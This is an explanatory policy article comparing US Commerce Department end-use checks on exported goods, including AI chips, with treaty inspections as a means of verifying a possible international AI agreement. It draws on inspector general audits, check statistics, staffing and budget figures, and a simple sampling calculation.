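# US overseas end-use checks compared with treaty inspection rights for AI

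## What are overseas end-use checks, and why compare them with treaty inspections?

An overseas end-use check is a visit by a US official to a foreign company to find out whether the company is genuine, and whether the goods it bought from the United States are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports and enforces export rules, runs the checks. BIS was making these visits long before AI became a concern of export policy. The goods now include AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run advanced AI systems, so the checks also interest people studying how states could verify an AI treaty.

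### Dual-use goods and export licenses

BIS mainly regulates "dual-use" items, which its *§ 730.3 "Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines as items with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The State Department regulates most weapons under separate rules. AI chips fit the dual-use definition well, since the same processor can help train a model for reading X-rays and a model for picking military targets.

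BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters work out from the item, destination, buyer and intended use whether they need a license, which is BIS's permission for the export, and often they don't. A sale that would otherwise need no license may require one, or be prohibited, because of who takes part in it, according to a guide in the National Law Review. BIS publishes lists of such parties. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. The less restrictive Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 license applications, at an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

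An export license is based on the buyer's assurances about who it is, where the goods will go and how they will be used. After the goods ship, BIS relies on paperwork and what it can learn by sending someone to look.

### Rules that follow the goods

The EAR still apply after goods leave the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, covers every item of US origin "wherever located". A Malaysian firm that buys an American server and resells it to a buyer in China must therefore follow US rules, though neither company is American. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that if a foreign reseller breaks the rules, BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment and an extradition, which the Justice Department handles.

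Some goods that have never been in the United States also fall under the EAR. A foreign product is covered if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few that face the tightest restrictions, and for certain products any amount is enough. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the EAR can also cover a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of particular US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The foreign direct product rules matter most for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. The text in force in April 2026 covered advanced computing chips bound for anywhere in the world.

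Not every item under the EAR needs a license, and BIS often changes which ones do. In 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's scheme for controlling the global spread of AI chips. In November 2026 it tightened the license requirements again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of goods to a user, place or purpose that the export rules forbid. The same rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or in other places under a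 US arms embargo. BIS (2026) explained that a company can rent American chips over a network, from a data center in a third country, without anyone shipping it a chip.

The United States claims legal authority over a very large number of chips in countries where it has no police, only a small corps of officers who can ask to visit.

### The end-use check

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined the checks twice in 2026. Its first report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement ...* (2026), dealt with the controls on Russia and Belarus. It divides a check into gathering information about an export, visiting the foreign end user (the company that is supposed to use the goods) in person, and assigning a rating. BIS or other US government staff make the visit. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department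 agency, describes checks as also including site visits to consignees and other parties to the sale.

Officials do pre-license checks before goods ship, to find out whether the buyer is real and reliable. They do post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive, to find out whether the goods are still there and being used as the buyer described. In fiscal 2025, about 97 percent of checks were post-shipment verifications. A bad result from one of these can lead to an investigation or block the buyer's next order, but it comes too late to stop the shipment that was checked.

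The auditors describe one check that BIS could not complete. The paperwork gave a Hong Kong location for the ultimate consignee, the final recipient of the goods. The company did not respond to the request for a check and turned out to have no location in Hong Kong. BIS rated the check "unverified", the category for checks it cannot complete, rather than "favorable" or "unfavorable". The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody at BIS nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover. The check was still useful because a consignee without an address is a warning sign, but someone in Washington had to act on that warning.

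### Treaty inspections and assurance

A treaty inspection is a visit that a state has committed in advance, by treaty, to accept under agreed rules on notice, access and reporting. If the state turns inspectors away without a reason the treaty allows, it breaches the treaty.

The best-known treaty inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their nuclear material in civilian use. Its staff visit nuclear sites, and cameras in tamper-indicating housings watch the material between visits. Iraq was a party to the treaty and under IAEA inspection in the 1980s, but for years the inspections gave false reassurance because Iraq was running a secret weapons program in buildings the inspectors did not check. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the agency's failure to notice partly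 to its early method, which relied heavily on mechanical, facility-by-facility inspections. The IAEA later moved to an approach that starts from the state as a whole and draws on a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities.

The inspectors in Iraq failed to provide assurance, which is the degree of confidence the parties can have that a serious violation would be detected in time. Assurance comes from verification, which Avellar and Grunewald define as obtaining the information needed to determine, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has broken the rules.

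What counts as "serious" and "in time" depends on the subject. The parties to an AI agreement might consider a few dozen missing chips minor but a hidden training run, the months-long computation that produces a new model, grave. Discovering that run two years later would help them very little. The inspector general's office uses the word "assurance" more loosely. Its auditors wrote that BIS's low rate of checks "does not provide assurance" that the checks are reducing the threat, which is a doubt about whether the program works at all. The treaty question is harder, because a program can do some good without reassuring a rival government.

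### Why the comparison arises

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency that would monitor safeguards and eventually try out data center inspections. A supporting "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield defends the analogy partly on the grounds that frontier training needs huge, visible, expensive facilities and a steady supply of chips, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' lists. Belfield also notes that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if more computing power stopped yielding better models or if developers learned to spread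 training over many sites.

An agreement of this kind needs inspectors who can enter data centers. No agency exists to do this, and some of the most important states might decline to join one. The United States would then have to rely on its existing export rules, which cover many of the relevant chips, and on the officers who make visits under them. This system is already running and needs no negotiation or ratification. Belfield's plan would also build on the existing chip export controls, using access to chips as the reward for cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald see a further benefit, since methods that work for export controls could later help monitor an international agreement.

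The second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts ...* (2026), concluded that BIS was doing too little to enforce its controls on exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS objected to the wording, saying that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The auditors agreed but replied that the checks are "the primary mechanism BIS uses to verify that exported items are not ...".

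BIS has federal agents, and its investigations led to the conviction of 65 individuals and companies in fiscal 2025, which site visits alone could not have achieved. But investigations are slow. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that an administrative case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure. Although BIS may detect the violation long before it closes the case, an agreement on AI could not wait years for the case to close. Seeing the goods in place while there is still time to act is mostly a job for end-use checks.

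### Four tests

Four questions decide how far a visit under export rules can do the work of a visit under a treaty.

A US end-use check depends on host-government consent, the permission of the state on whose territory it takes place. BIS (2020) states in the EAR that US law authorises its staff to carry out both kinds of check in other countries, and that they are to act there with due care and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host government's laws. US law cannot, however, make China open a warehouse in Shenzhen to them. Treaty inspectors also need the host government's consent, but they have it in writing before they set out.

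BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year. Even a small share can still be useful against smugglers with many sites. If inspectors visited one site in a hundred at random, a smuggler with one bad site would have a 1 percent chance of a visit, and a smuggler with ten would have a nearly 10 percent chance of at least one visit. BIS should do better than random selection because its staff look for high-risk shipments, but the auditors found that it has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance. Coverage also depends on which goods the rules include. A treaty could apply to every advanced chip in a country, whereas the EAR do not cover chips made without US parts or technology.

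Avellar and Grunewald separate three things worth verifying: where the chips are, who has them, and what the computing power is for. An officer in a server room is well placed to establish where the chips are and can make some progress on who has them. Verifying their use is much harder, because a rack of processors looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes this problem more pressing, since a data center can now violate the EAR through its choice of customers even if every chip is at the location specified in its license.

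End-use checks and treaty inspections differ in who can rely on the results. After an end-use check, a BIS specialist enters the outcome in an internal database, and a BIS supervisor decides the final rating. This suits an agency deciding whom to trust with the next shipment. But other governments have no say in the rating and no right to see the evidence, so a rival would have little reason to trust the result. A treaty can give the findings to all parties or let each side inspect the other. US officers can visit data centers abroad for export checks, such as one in Johor, but the checks give nobody a right to inspect data centers in the United States.

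## How does BIS carry out a check?

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit on Russia and Belarus lists five steps in an end-use check: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Only the inspection takes place at the foreign company. Export compliance specialists, analysts in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, choose the shipments and keep the records. Export control officers, whom BIS posts at US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. In a hypothetical case, an American company has shipped forty AI servers, under a BIS license, to a cloud computing company in Singapore, and BIS wants to know what became of them.

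### Choosing a shipment

Targeting is the selection of exports to check. Each specialist covers a region, and the one for Singapore would come across the servers while searching shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. BIS's annual strategy, the End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines, gives priority to high-risk dual-use items, emerging technologies and destinations of strategic concern, so AI servers would probably rank high. Specialists may also pick exports that needed no license or act on requests from elsewhere in government. Most of those requests come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), an audit of checks from fiscal 2015 to 2017.

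Specialists look for warning signs. *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a slide presentation by Gonzales, the export control officer in Frankfurt, lists many of them. One is a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport) named as the final destination. Another is a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, so a furniture importer that ordered forty AI servers would attract attention.

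BIS usually requests documents before it sends anyone. It asks whichever party to the export is likely to have them, often the exporter or the freight forwarder, and generally does a post-shipment verification only if the documents don't answer the specialist's question. Gonzales said BIS examines the records of more than 2,000 shipments a year, and assured companies that the requests are routine and don't imply any particular suspicion. For a pre-license check, the specialist starts from a pending license application instead. A supervisor has to approve either kind of check.

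### Arranging the visit

The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both of the check. The export control officer then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. *BIS activities conducted outside the United States* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires BIS officials to coordinate any action abroad with the appropriate US agencies and to act consistently with international agreements to which the United States is a party. Because of the notice, the company in Singapore would know that an officer was coming. If it had resold the servers, it would have some time to think of an explanation or find other machines to show.

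The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* describes ECOs as BIS special agents who join the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service on limited appointments. Part of their job is to explain US rules to local companies and officials. In countries that no ECO covers, a pair of special agents may fly in from the United States under the Sentinel Program. Embassy commercial officers, whose main work is to help American firms sell abroad, also make some of the visits.

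Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for papers so that the officer knows what to look for on site. They include the face of the license with all its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading (the carrier's record of the cargo), the purchase order or invoice, and a description or photograph of the product. If the license for the Singapore servers barred certain customers from using them, for example, an officer who had not seen the conditions would not know to ask about customers. However, BIS does not make obtaining these papers mandatory.

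In the American view, the foreign company has duties of its own. Gonzales cites a provision of the EAR that requires foreign recipients to produce their records on request for BIS to inspect and copy. As a condition of receiving the goods, recipients must also tell BIS, if it asks, what happened to the goods. Neither duty gives an officer the right to enter the company's premises.

### At the company

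On site in Singapore, the officer would look for the servers, compare them with the invoice and ask what they run and for whom. The officer would also gather evidence such as photographs, emails and shipping documents. In a pre-license check, there are no servers to count yet, so the result depends on the officer's judgment of the buyer.

In one case that Gonzales presents, an American company sold integrated circuits, transistors and amplifiers to a British company. The export needed no license. The buyer had put false information on its end-user statement, the form on which a buyer declares who will use the goods, and the seller believed that the end user was in Britain. The seller's records would presumably have listed a British end user too, which is a good argument for visiting some buyers whose paperwork looks fine.

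After the check, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist passes the recommendation to a supervisor who has not been to the site.

### The three ratings

The table shows what each rating means, the follow-up that BIS's guidance calls for, and the results of the 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS's database marked as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | When BIS gives it | What should follow | Russia and Belarus checks |
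|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is complying fully with the license and the export rules | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion | An entry on the internal watch list and an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | An entry on the internal watch list and, in some cases, a nomination to the Unverified List | 94 |

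The Office of Enforcement Analysis uses its watch list to flag parties for extra screening when they apply for an export license. The list is little help with sales that need no license. BIS opens a file called an investigative lead when it has information worth pursuing, and the lead can become a criminal or administrative case.

The specialist decides whether to nominate a company to the Unverified List, which exporters can see. Gonzales gives three grounds for listing a company: BIS cannot locate or contact it, the company cannot confirm what finally happened to the goods, or the host government refuses to schedule the check promptly. The Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* warns that a company BIS cannot check may also face more scrutiny in license reviews or be added to the stricter Entity List.

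An "unverified" rating can therefore mean that an officer found an empty lot at the company's address, or that a government kept the officer out of an honest company's factory. Readers cannot tell from the rating which of these happened, and even the trip report may not show whether the company was hiding anything.

The auditors have also defined "favorable" in two ways. In 2020, a favorable rating meant that the party was a reliable recipient of American goods, which is a judgment about a company. In 2026, it meant that the end user was using the item in full compliance with the rules, which is a judgment about particular goods on the day of the visit. The 2026 definition makes no sense for a pre-license check, because the item has not arrived yet.

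### How specialists choose in practice

The Russia and Belarus audit tested how well BIS follows these steps. BIS was already refusing licenses for high-risk exports to the two countries, so specialists were mostly looking for goods that might reach them through other countries. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks and reviewed 157 of the 676 checks: all 38 unfavorable ones, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favorable ones that the auditors picked by judgment. Because most of the sampled checks went badly, percentages from the sample do not represent the whole program, but they do describe the cases in which BIS's next move mattered most.

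Most of the eight specialists did not know about the annual targeting strategy or did not use it. One searched for transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Some checked whether a buyer had broken the rules before, and others did not mention doing so. None assessed the risks for their region, and they did not record the analysis behind their choices. The Singapore company's chance of a visit might depend on which specialist covered the region.

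Specialists also work with poor tools. They sift through millions of shipping records a year using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS tracks checks in the Investigative Management System-Redesign, a database it originally designed for investigative leads and cases. The database cannot merge data from several sources or suggest candidates for a check. It also cannot import a shipment from the export records, so specialists type in the details by hand. Some new specialists lack the clearance to query certain export systems and work from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues pull for them.

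The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had found much the same in its 2020 audit. The auditors spoke to six of the seven specialists then in the job. The specialists' searches went back from one month to three years, and each filled in several database fields in their own way. For five targeting criteria that they could test against the data, the auditors checked whether specialists had recorded the matching reason for opening the check. The recorded reason matched the criterion at most 66 percent of the time.

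BIS replied to the 2020 audit that it had given specialists written guidance. The auditors accepted this, but found that each specialist had developed a personal method, in most cases over many years, which BIS would lose when the specialist left. A specialist who has watched one region's trade for a decade may well spot things that a checklist would miss, and differences in method do not prove that the choices were bad. BIS also pointed out that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it took as evidence of effectiveness.

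That figure is correct, but 94 of those 132 checks were unverified, and only 38, or about 6 percent of the total, turned up signs of a violation. The specialists also kept no record of why they passed over other shipments, so nobody can tell whether a different method would have caught more.

### Missing records

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks. For 111 of them (71 percent), the database lacked shipping documents, other supporting records or the evidence staff had collected on site. Specialists produced further documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report. Some specialists had kept emails, invoices and sales contracts in their own files outside the database.

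Many of the gaps probably broke no written rule, because BIS's guidance explicitly requires only that the trip report be in the database. The review is still weak, because supervisors decide the final rating mainly from the trip report, and specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping papers when they sent a check for closure. If the officer in Singapore had counted 38 servers and written "servers present", a supervisor without the photographs or the invoice could not have noticed the discrepancy.

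Poor records also limit what BIS could show another government if it ever chose to share its results.

In 2020, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found longer delays. Special agents made 39 Sentinel trips in fiscal 2015 to 2017, each covering several checks, and submitted only ten of the trip reports by the 30-day deadline. One team visited Israel in mid-November 2015 and reported within a month, but specialists entered 17 of its checks in the database only in September 2016, and another 25 between the end of October and early December. The results of two other trips took 463 days to appear.

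Some checks seem to be missing from the database. The auditors found no evidence in it of checks in 12 of the 20 countries BIS targeted for Sentinel trips in fiscal 2017, and officials told them that staff kept some planned checks on a shared drive and never entered them. Of the 3,106 checks BIS completed over the three years, 1,440 had the same opening and closing date, which is very unlikely to be accurate for a process that involves a foreign visit.

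### What follows a bad result

Seven of the 38 unfavorable Russia and Belarus checks had no investigative lead. BIS officials told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that specialists should have created a lead each time, and attributed the omissions to alternative actions or a lack of oversight.

The watch list has larger gaps. BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the list within days of the end of a check. Specialists added the party on time, by the auditors' standard, in 26 of the 94 unverified checks. They took between two months and a year in 30 cases and longer than a year in 23, and in 15 they had never added the party. The longest delay was 706 days, during which the company could have applied for licenses without triggering the extra screening. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the heavy workload when sanctions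 on Russia and Belarus were at their height. The figures partly support this, since specialists were on time with 4 of 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 and 22 of 65 in fiscal 2023.

Nominations to the Unverified List were rare. None of the unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. Nomination is optional, so a low number is not a fault in itself, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the party in 19 of the checks. BIS never nominated the Hong Kong consignee with no Hong Kong address, so the next American exporter would not have found it on the public list.

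### Checks that BIS left open in China and Hong Kong

In its June 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. It found 99 still open in the database, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million. The public report omits what they were at BIS's request, but BIS had approved the checks because the items were of concern for reasons such as national security or possible military use.

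In most of the other 76 checks, BIS had made the visit but not finished the work. Its guidance gives specialists ten days to submit a favorable result to the supervisor and five days to submit any other result. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight that had been open for two years or longer. As a result, specialists had failed to open investigative leads for five checks and had left the Chinese parties to 13 checks off the watch list.

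The auditors traced the problem to BIS's own lack of oversight, not to Chinese refusals, although China does restrict American visits. BIS management learned of the overdue and missing checks only because of the audit. A supervisor explained that the database cannot alert anyone to an outstanding check, so staff can find one only by opening each record. The auditors' recommendations included having supervisors make sure specialists tell officers to conduct the checks, which suggests that in at least some of the 23 cases the officer never received the request.

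If Chinese authorities had turned an officer away, BIS could ordinarily have rated the check unverified, put the company on the watch list and considered it for the Unverified List. When nobody attempted a check, BIS had no result to act on, and the company remained in the same position as one BIS had never considered visiting. After the audit, BIS put internal notices in the database so that the companies in these 23 cases would receive more scrutiny before they obtained further American goods.

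BIS needs no treaty or foreign government's permission to count its own open files, and an inspectorate with full treaty rights would fail in the same way if it lost track of the visits it had approved. The open files are also weak evidence about the 543 of 642 checks that BIS did close, because the June audit did not set out to judge the quality of the visits.

In its 2020 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found the same problem on a smaller scale. As of April 2018, BIS had the results of 27 visits but had not closed the files. Fourteen had a preliminary rating of "favorable", and eight had a rating of "limited", a fourth category that the 2026 audits do not list. Two of the files dated from fiscal 2012 and concerned exports from 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so if either visit had revealed one, BIS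 might already have lost its chance to pursue it.

### BIS's replies

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May 2026 audit. It agreed to write down how specialists should select shipments and where they should keep the evidence, and to train staff and supervisors in the procedure. It also agreed to target shipments systematically, with red flags and trend reports, and to add controls so that supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check.

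BIS rejected a recommendation to study the cost of automated tools because work on such tools was already under way, "pending available funding". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General decided that this met the purpose of the recommendation. BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that a target number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets an annual target for checks, and asked it to reconsider.

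BIS accepted both recommendations from the June audit. It will set up quality controls to track each verification from approval to closure, and the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement will receive regular updates on the outcomes. In its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS also promised to fix "the last administration's weaknesses" in export enforcement. It is hard to attribute the problems entirely to that administration, because the 2020 audit found unfinished files and improvised methods in checks from fiscal 2015 to 2017, years before it took office.

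BIS has sometimes accepted a recommendation without changing much. It generally agreed with the three recommendations made in 2020, including one to develop standard procedures for selecting and reviewing checks. The guides it then produced explained how to enter data in the database. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in its May 2026 audit that the guides lacked the detail to help specialists identify high-risk shipments and did not require anyone to record how they made their selections.

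BIS has no plans to add automatic alerts to the database. It intends to replace its information systems altogether, which will cost money. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported growing bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts to the bureau's budget. Congress recently provided extra funds, but specifically to hire more export control officers. More officers should mean more visits, so unless BIS also improves the work at headquarters, the specialists will have more trip reports to enter by hand and more follow-up to remember.

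## How many checks can BIS make, and what do they cover?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 987 five years earlier. About a dozen officers abroad made most of the 2025 checks. The total is very small compared with the millions of shipments the US exports each year.

### Checks per year

The 2025 figures in the table are those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported to Congress. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for those fiscal years. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. For 2024 there is only a rounded total, in the BIS *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*.

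| Fiscal year | Checks completed | Countries | Pre-license checks | Share made by export control officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 987 | 37 | 74 | not given |
| 2021 | 1,030 | 49 | 120 | not given |
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 | 84 | 64%, plus 14% by temporary officers |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 62 | 54 | 79% |
| 2024 | over 1,440 | 60 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | 54 | 88% |

Pre-license checks have become rarer while the total number of end-use checks has grown. BIS made 54 pre-license checks in fiscal 2025 and was processing about 30,500 license applications a year, so it visited the buyer beforehand for roughly one application in 560. For the rest, it relied on documents and intelligence.

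Some of the growth followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. BIS sent temporary officers to Finland, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan that year to look for goods on their way to Russia. Auditors found 2,988 checks in BIS's database for fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which 676, or 23 percent, mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS can evidently shift the program to a new priority within months. But the program has so few staff that BIS must divide its visits between AI chips and the electronics and machinery that Russia wants for its weapons.

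### Checks per officer

In its reply to the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS said it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations during fiscal 2022 and 2023. It had set up three of those locations only in 2022. Two Sentinel Program agents handled countries outside the officers' regions.

The auditors found 2,988 checks over two years, or about 136 per year for each of the 11 officers. That overstates the officers' workload, because other people made many of the visits. The total is also uncertain, since BIS's annual reports add up to only 2,660 completed checks for the same two years, perhaps because the database includes checks that BIS had opened but not finished. If the permanent officers made 64 percent of the completed checks in the first year and 79 percent in the second, they made about 1,930, or 88 each per year.

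The pace has since risen. Export control officers made about 1,620 of the fiscal 2025 checks, and BIS had 12 officers overseas in the middle of that year, or about 135 checks each. At that rate, an officer has to finish a check about every two working days, while also travelling, writing trip reports and explaining American rules to local companies. Officers can presumably make several visits on one trip, and many checks may be short. Carefully counting the processors in a large data center would take longer than visiting a distributor's office, so an officer might not be able to inspect 135 data centers in a year.

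The 12 officers, each covering a region, worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) describes a bill whose sponsors complained that dozens of countries had no assigned officer. Of the five countries for which BIS tightened chip licensing in November 2026, only Singapore had a resident officer in mid-2025.

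### Money for more officers

In its fiscal 2026 budget request, BIS called 12 officers "far too few to enforce export controls worldwide" and asked for 18 more. It sought $303 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million in fiscal 2024. Congress gave it $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, a lawyer's commentary (Torres 2026).

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, which covers the same request, describes all 25 as export control officers, but Kessler's wording is broader, so a few may be analysts. The official count of overseas staff has roughly doubled in a year, though Kessler did not say how many of the 25 had already taken up their posts.

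The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027. The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. Congress sets the final amount.

If every officer kept up the 2025 pace, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year and 65 could make about 8,800. Neither number is a sound basis for planning, because new officers need time to learn a region and BIS would probably post some of them to places with fewer American goods to inspect. Adding officers also cannot increase the number of checks in a country whose government refuses to allow them.

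The checks look fairly cheap. The fiscal 2026 budget request included $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, when BIS hoped to have 30 officers abroad. If the money were mainly for those officers, each would cost about $650,000 a year, and a check at the 2025 pace would cost a little under $5,000. This rough estimate leaves out the work in Washington before and after each visit.

Investigating the leads from checks that turn up problems could become the bottleneck. The BIS field agents who do this work had an average of 23 cases each in 2025, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had six to ten. BIS seems to have understood that officers alone would not be enough, and its fiscal 2027 request would pay for 290 more agents and 57 more analysts in the office that chooses which shipments to check.

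### Coverage of China and Hong Kong

A June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared the number of post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong with all American exports there. The table gives the audit's figures, except for the last column and the percentage in the bottom row, which are calculated by dividing those figures.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share of exports | Roughly one in |
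|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 |

The auditors describe this coverage as "less than 1 percent", but even in the best year, BIS selected only one eightieth of 1 percent.

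The percentages are shares of export records, and a crate of spare parts counts as much as a rack of AI servers. They therefore don't measure the share of valuable or dangerous goods that officers saw. They may also understate what BIS learned, since an officer who visits a company that has received fifty shipments can learn something about all of them.

In other ways the table overstates the number of checks, because it counts all those BIS approved, including 23 that officers never carried out. Axelrod (2023), then head of export enforcement at BIS, testified that the Chinese government had not allowed a check for over two years before a policy change in October 2022. Most of the 146 approvals listed for 2021 and 2022 must therefore have been for visits in Hong Kong, or for visits in mainland China that had to wait.

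Axelrod also said that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the change. The jump from 62 approvals to 238 fits this account, as specialists had more reason to request visits once officers could make them. An increase in staff can't explain the jump, since BIS reported 11 officers in both years.

### A percentage of what?

BIS objected when the auditors made this kind of comparison in the Russia and Belarus report. It argued that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that its officers cannot check goods regulated by other agencies. It also argued that many of the remaining exports, such as farm products, pose too little national security risk to justify a visit.

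BIS's point about jurisdiction seems overstated, since the EAR apply to nearly all American goods that other agencies do not control, including those not on BIS's control list. Its point about risk is much stronger, because having an officer in Beijing check soybean shipments would not make anyone safer.

The auditors accepted that many exports pose little risk, but replied that BIS still needs a better way to find the high-risk ones, and that limited staff makes a systematic method more necessary. BIS rejects the auditors' denominator but has not produced a better one, because it refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check.

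Public figures allow a few rough substitutes, including licensed exports. These were worth $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023, or 0.4 percent of all American exports by value. Another 0.9 percent left under license exceptions, which let exporters ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license. BIS approved 32,365 license applications that year and completed 1,509 checks, or nearly five checks for every hundred approvals, which looks far better than one in 8,000.

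Comparing checks with licenses overstates coverage, because one license can cover many shipments and many checks concern goods that needed no license. BIS reported about 214,000 shipments in fiscal 2023 across three groups of goods that used to be under the State Department's stricter munitions rules: military items (such as aircraft parts), spacecraft and firearms. Even if officers had spent every check that year on these groups, they would have reached only about seven shipments in a thousand.

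The share of exports that BIS checks can change a hundredfold depending on which exports are counted. If 1 percent of the exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024 were risky enough to deserve a check, the 174 verifications covered about 1 percent of the risky exports. If only one export in a thousand deserved a check, they covered nearly 10 percent. BIS may well be right that it checks a respectable share of the shipments that matter, but neither BIS nor its critics can show whether that is true without an estimate of the number of risky shipments.

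For an AI agreement, the obvious unit to inspect is the site where the chips are, because large buyers concentrate their chips in data centers and one visit can cover thousands of processors. If there were 500 such sites outside the United States, a number chosen only for illustration, the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 would have been enough to visit each one three times. But officers also check many other goods, and BIS's report for that year does not break the checks down by product, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned AI chips.

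Congress does require BIS to report how many checks it makes on one type of product. The requirement, from a 1998 law, covers high-performance computers in a long list of countries that includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The number was zero in fiscal 2022 and 2023 because BIS had issued no licenses for those computers. The requirement is narrow and reveals little about AI servers, but Congress could easily write a similar one for AI chips.

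A list of known data centers would still leave out the sites that smugglers use. Inspectors could visit every declared data center in Southeast Asia and miss servers that had already left the region. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies there. If the charge is right, the servers were worth more than a quarter of everything that American companies exported under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023.

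### What a few visits can find

A small sample can be more useful than the percentages suggest. Imagine 100 sites that hold AI chips, 10 of which have diverted some of them. Inspectors pick five sites at random. The chance that the first is clean is 90 in 100, the chance that the next is also clean is 89 in 99, and so on:

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58

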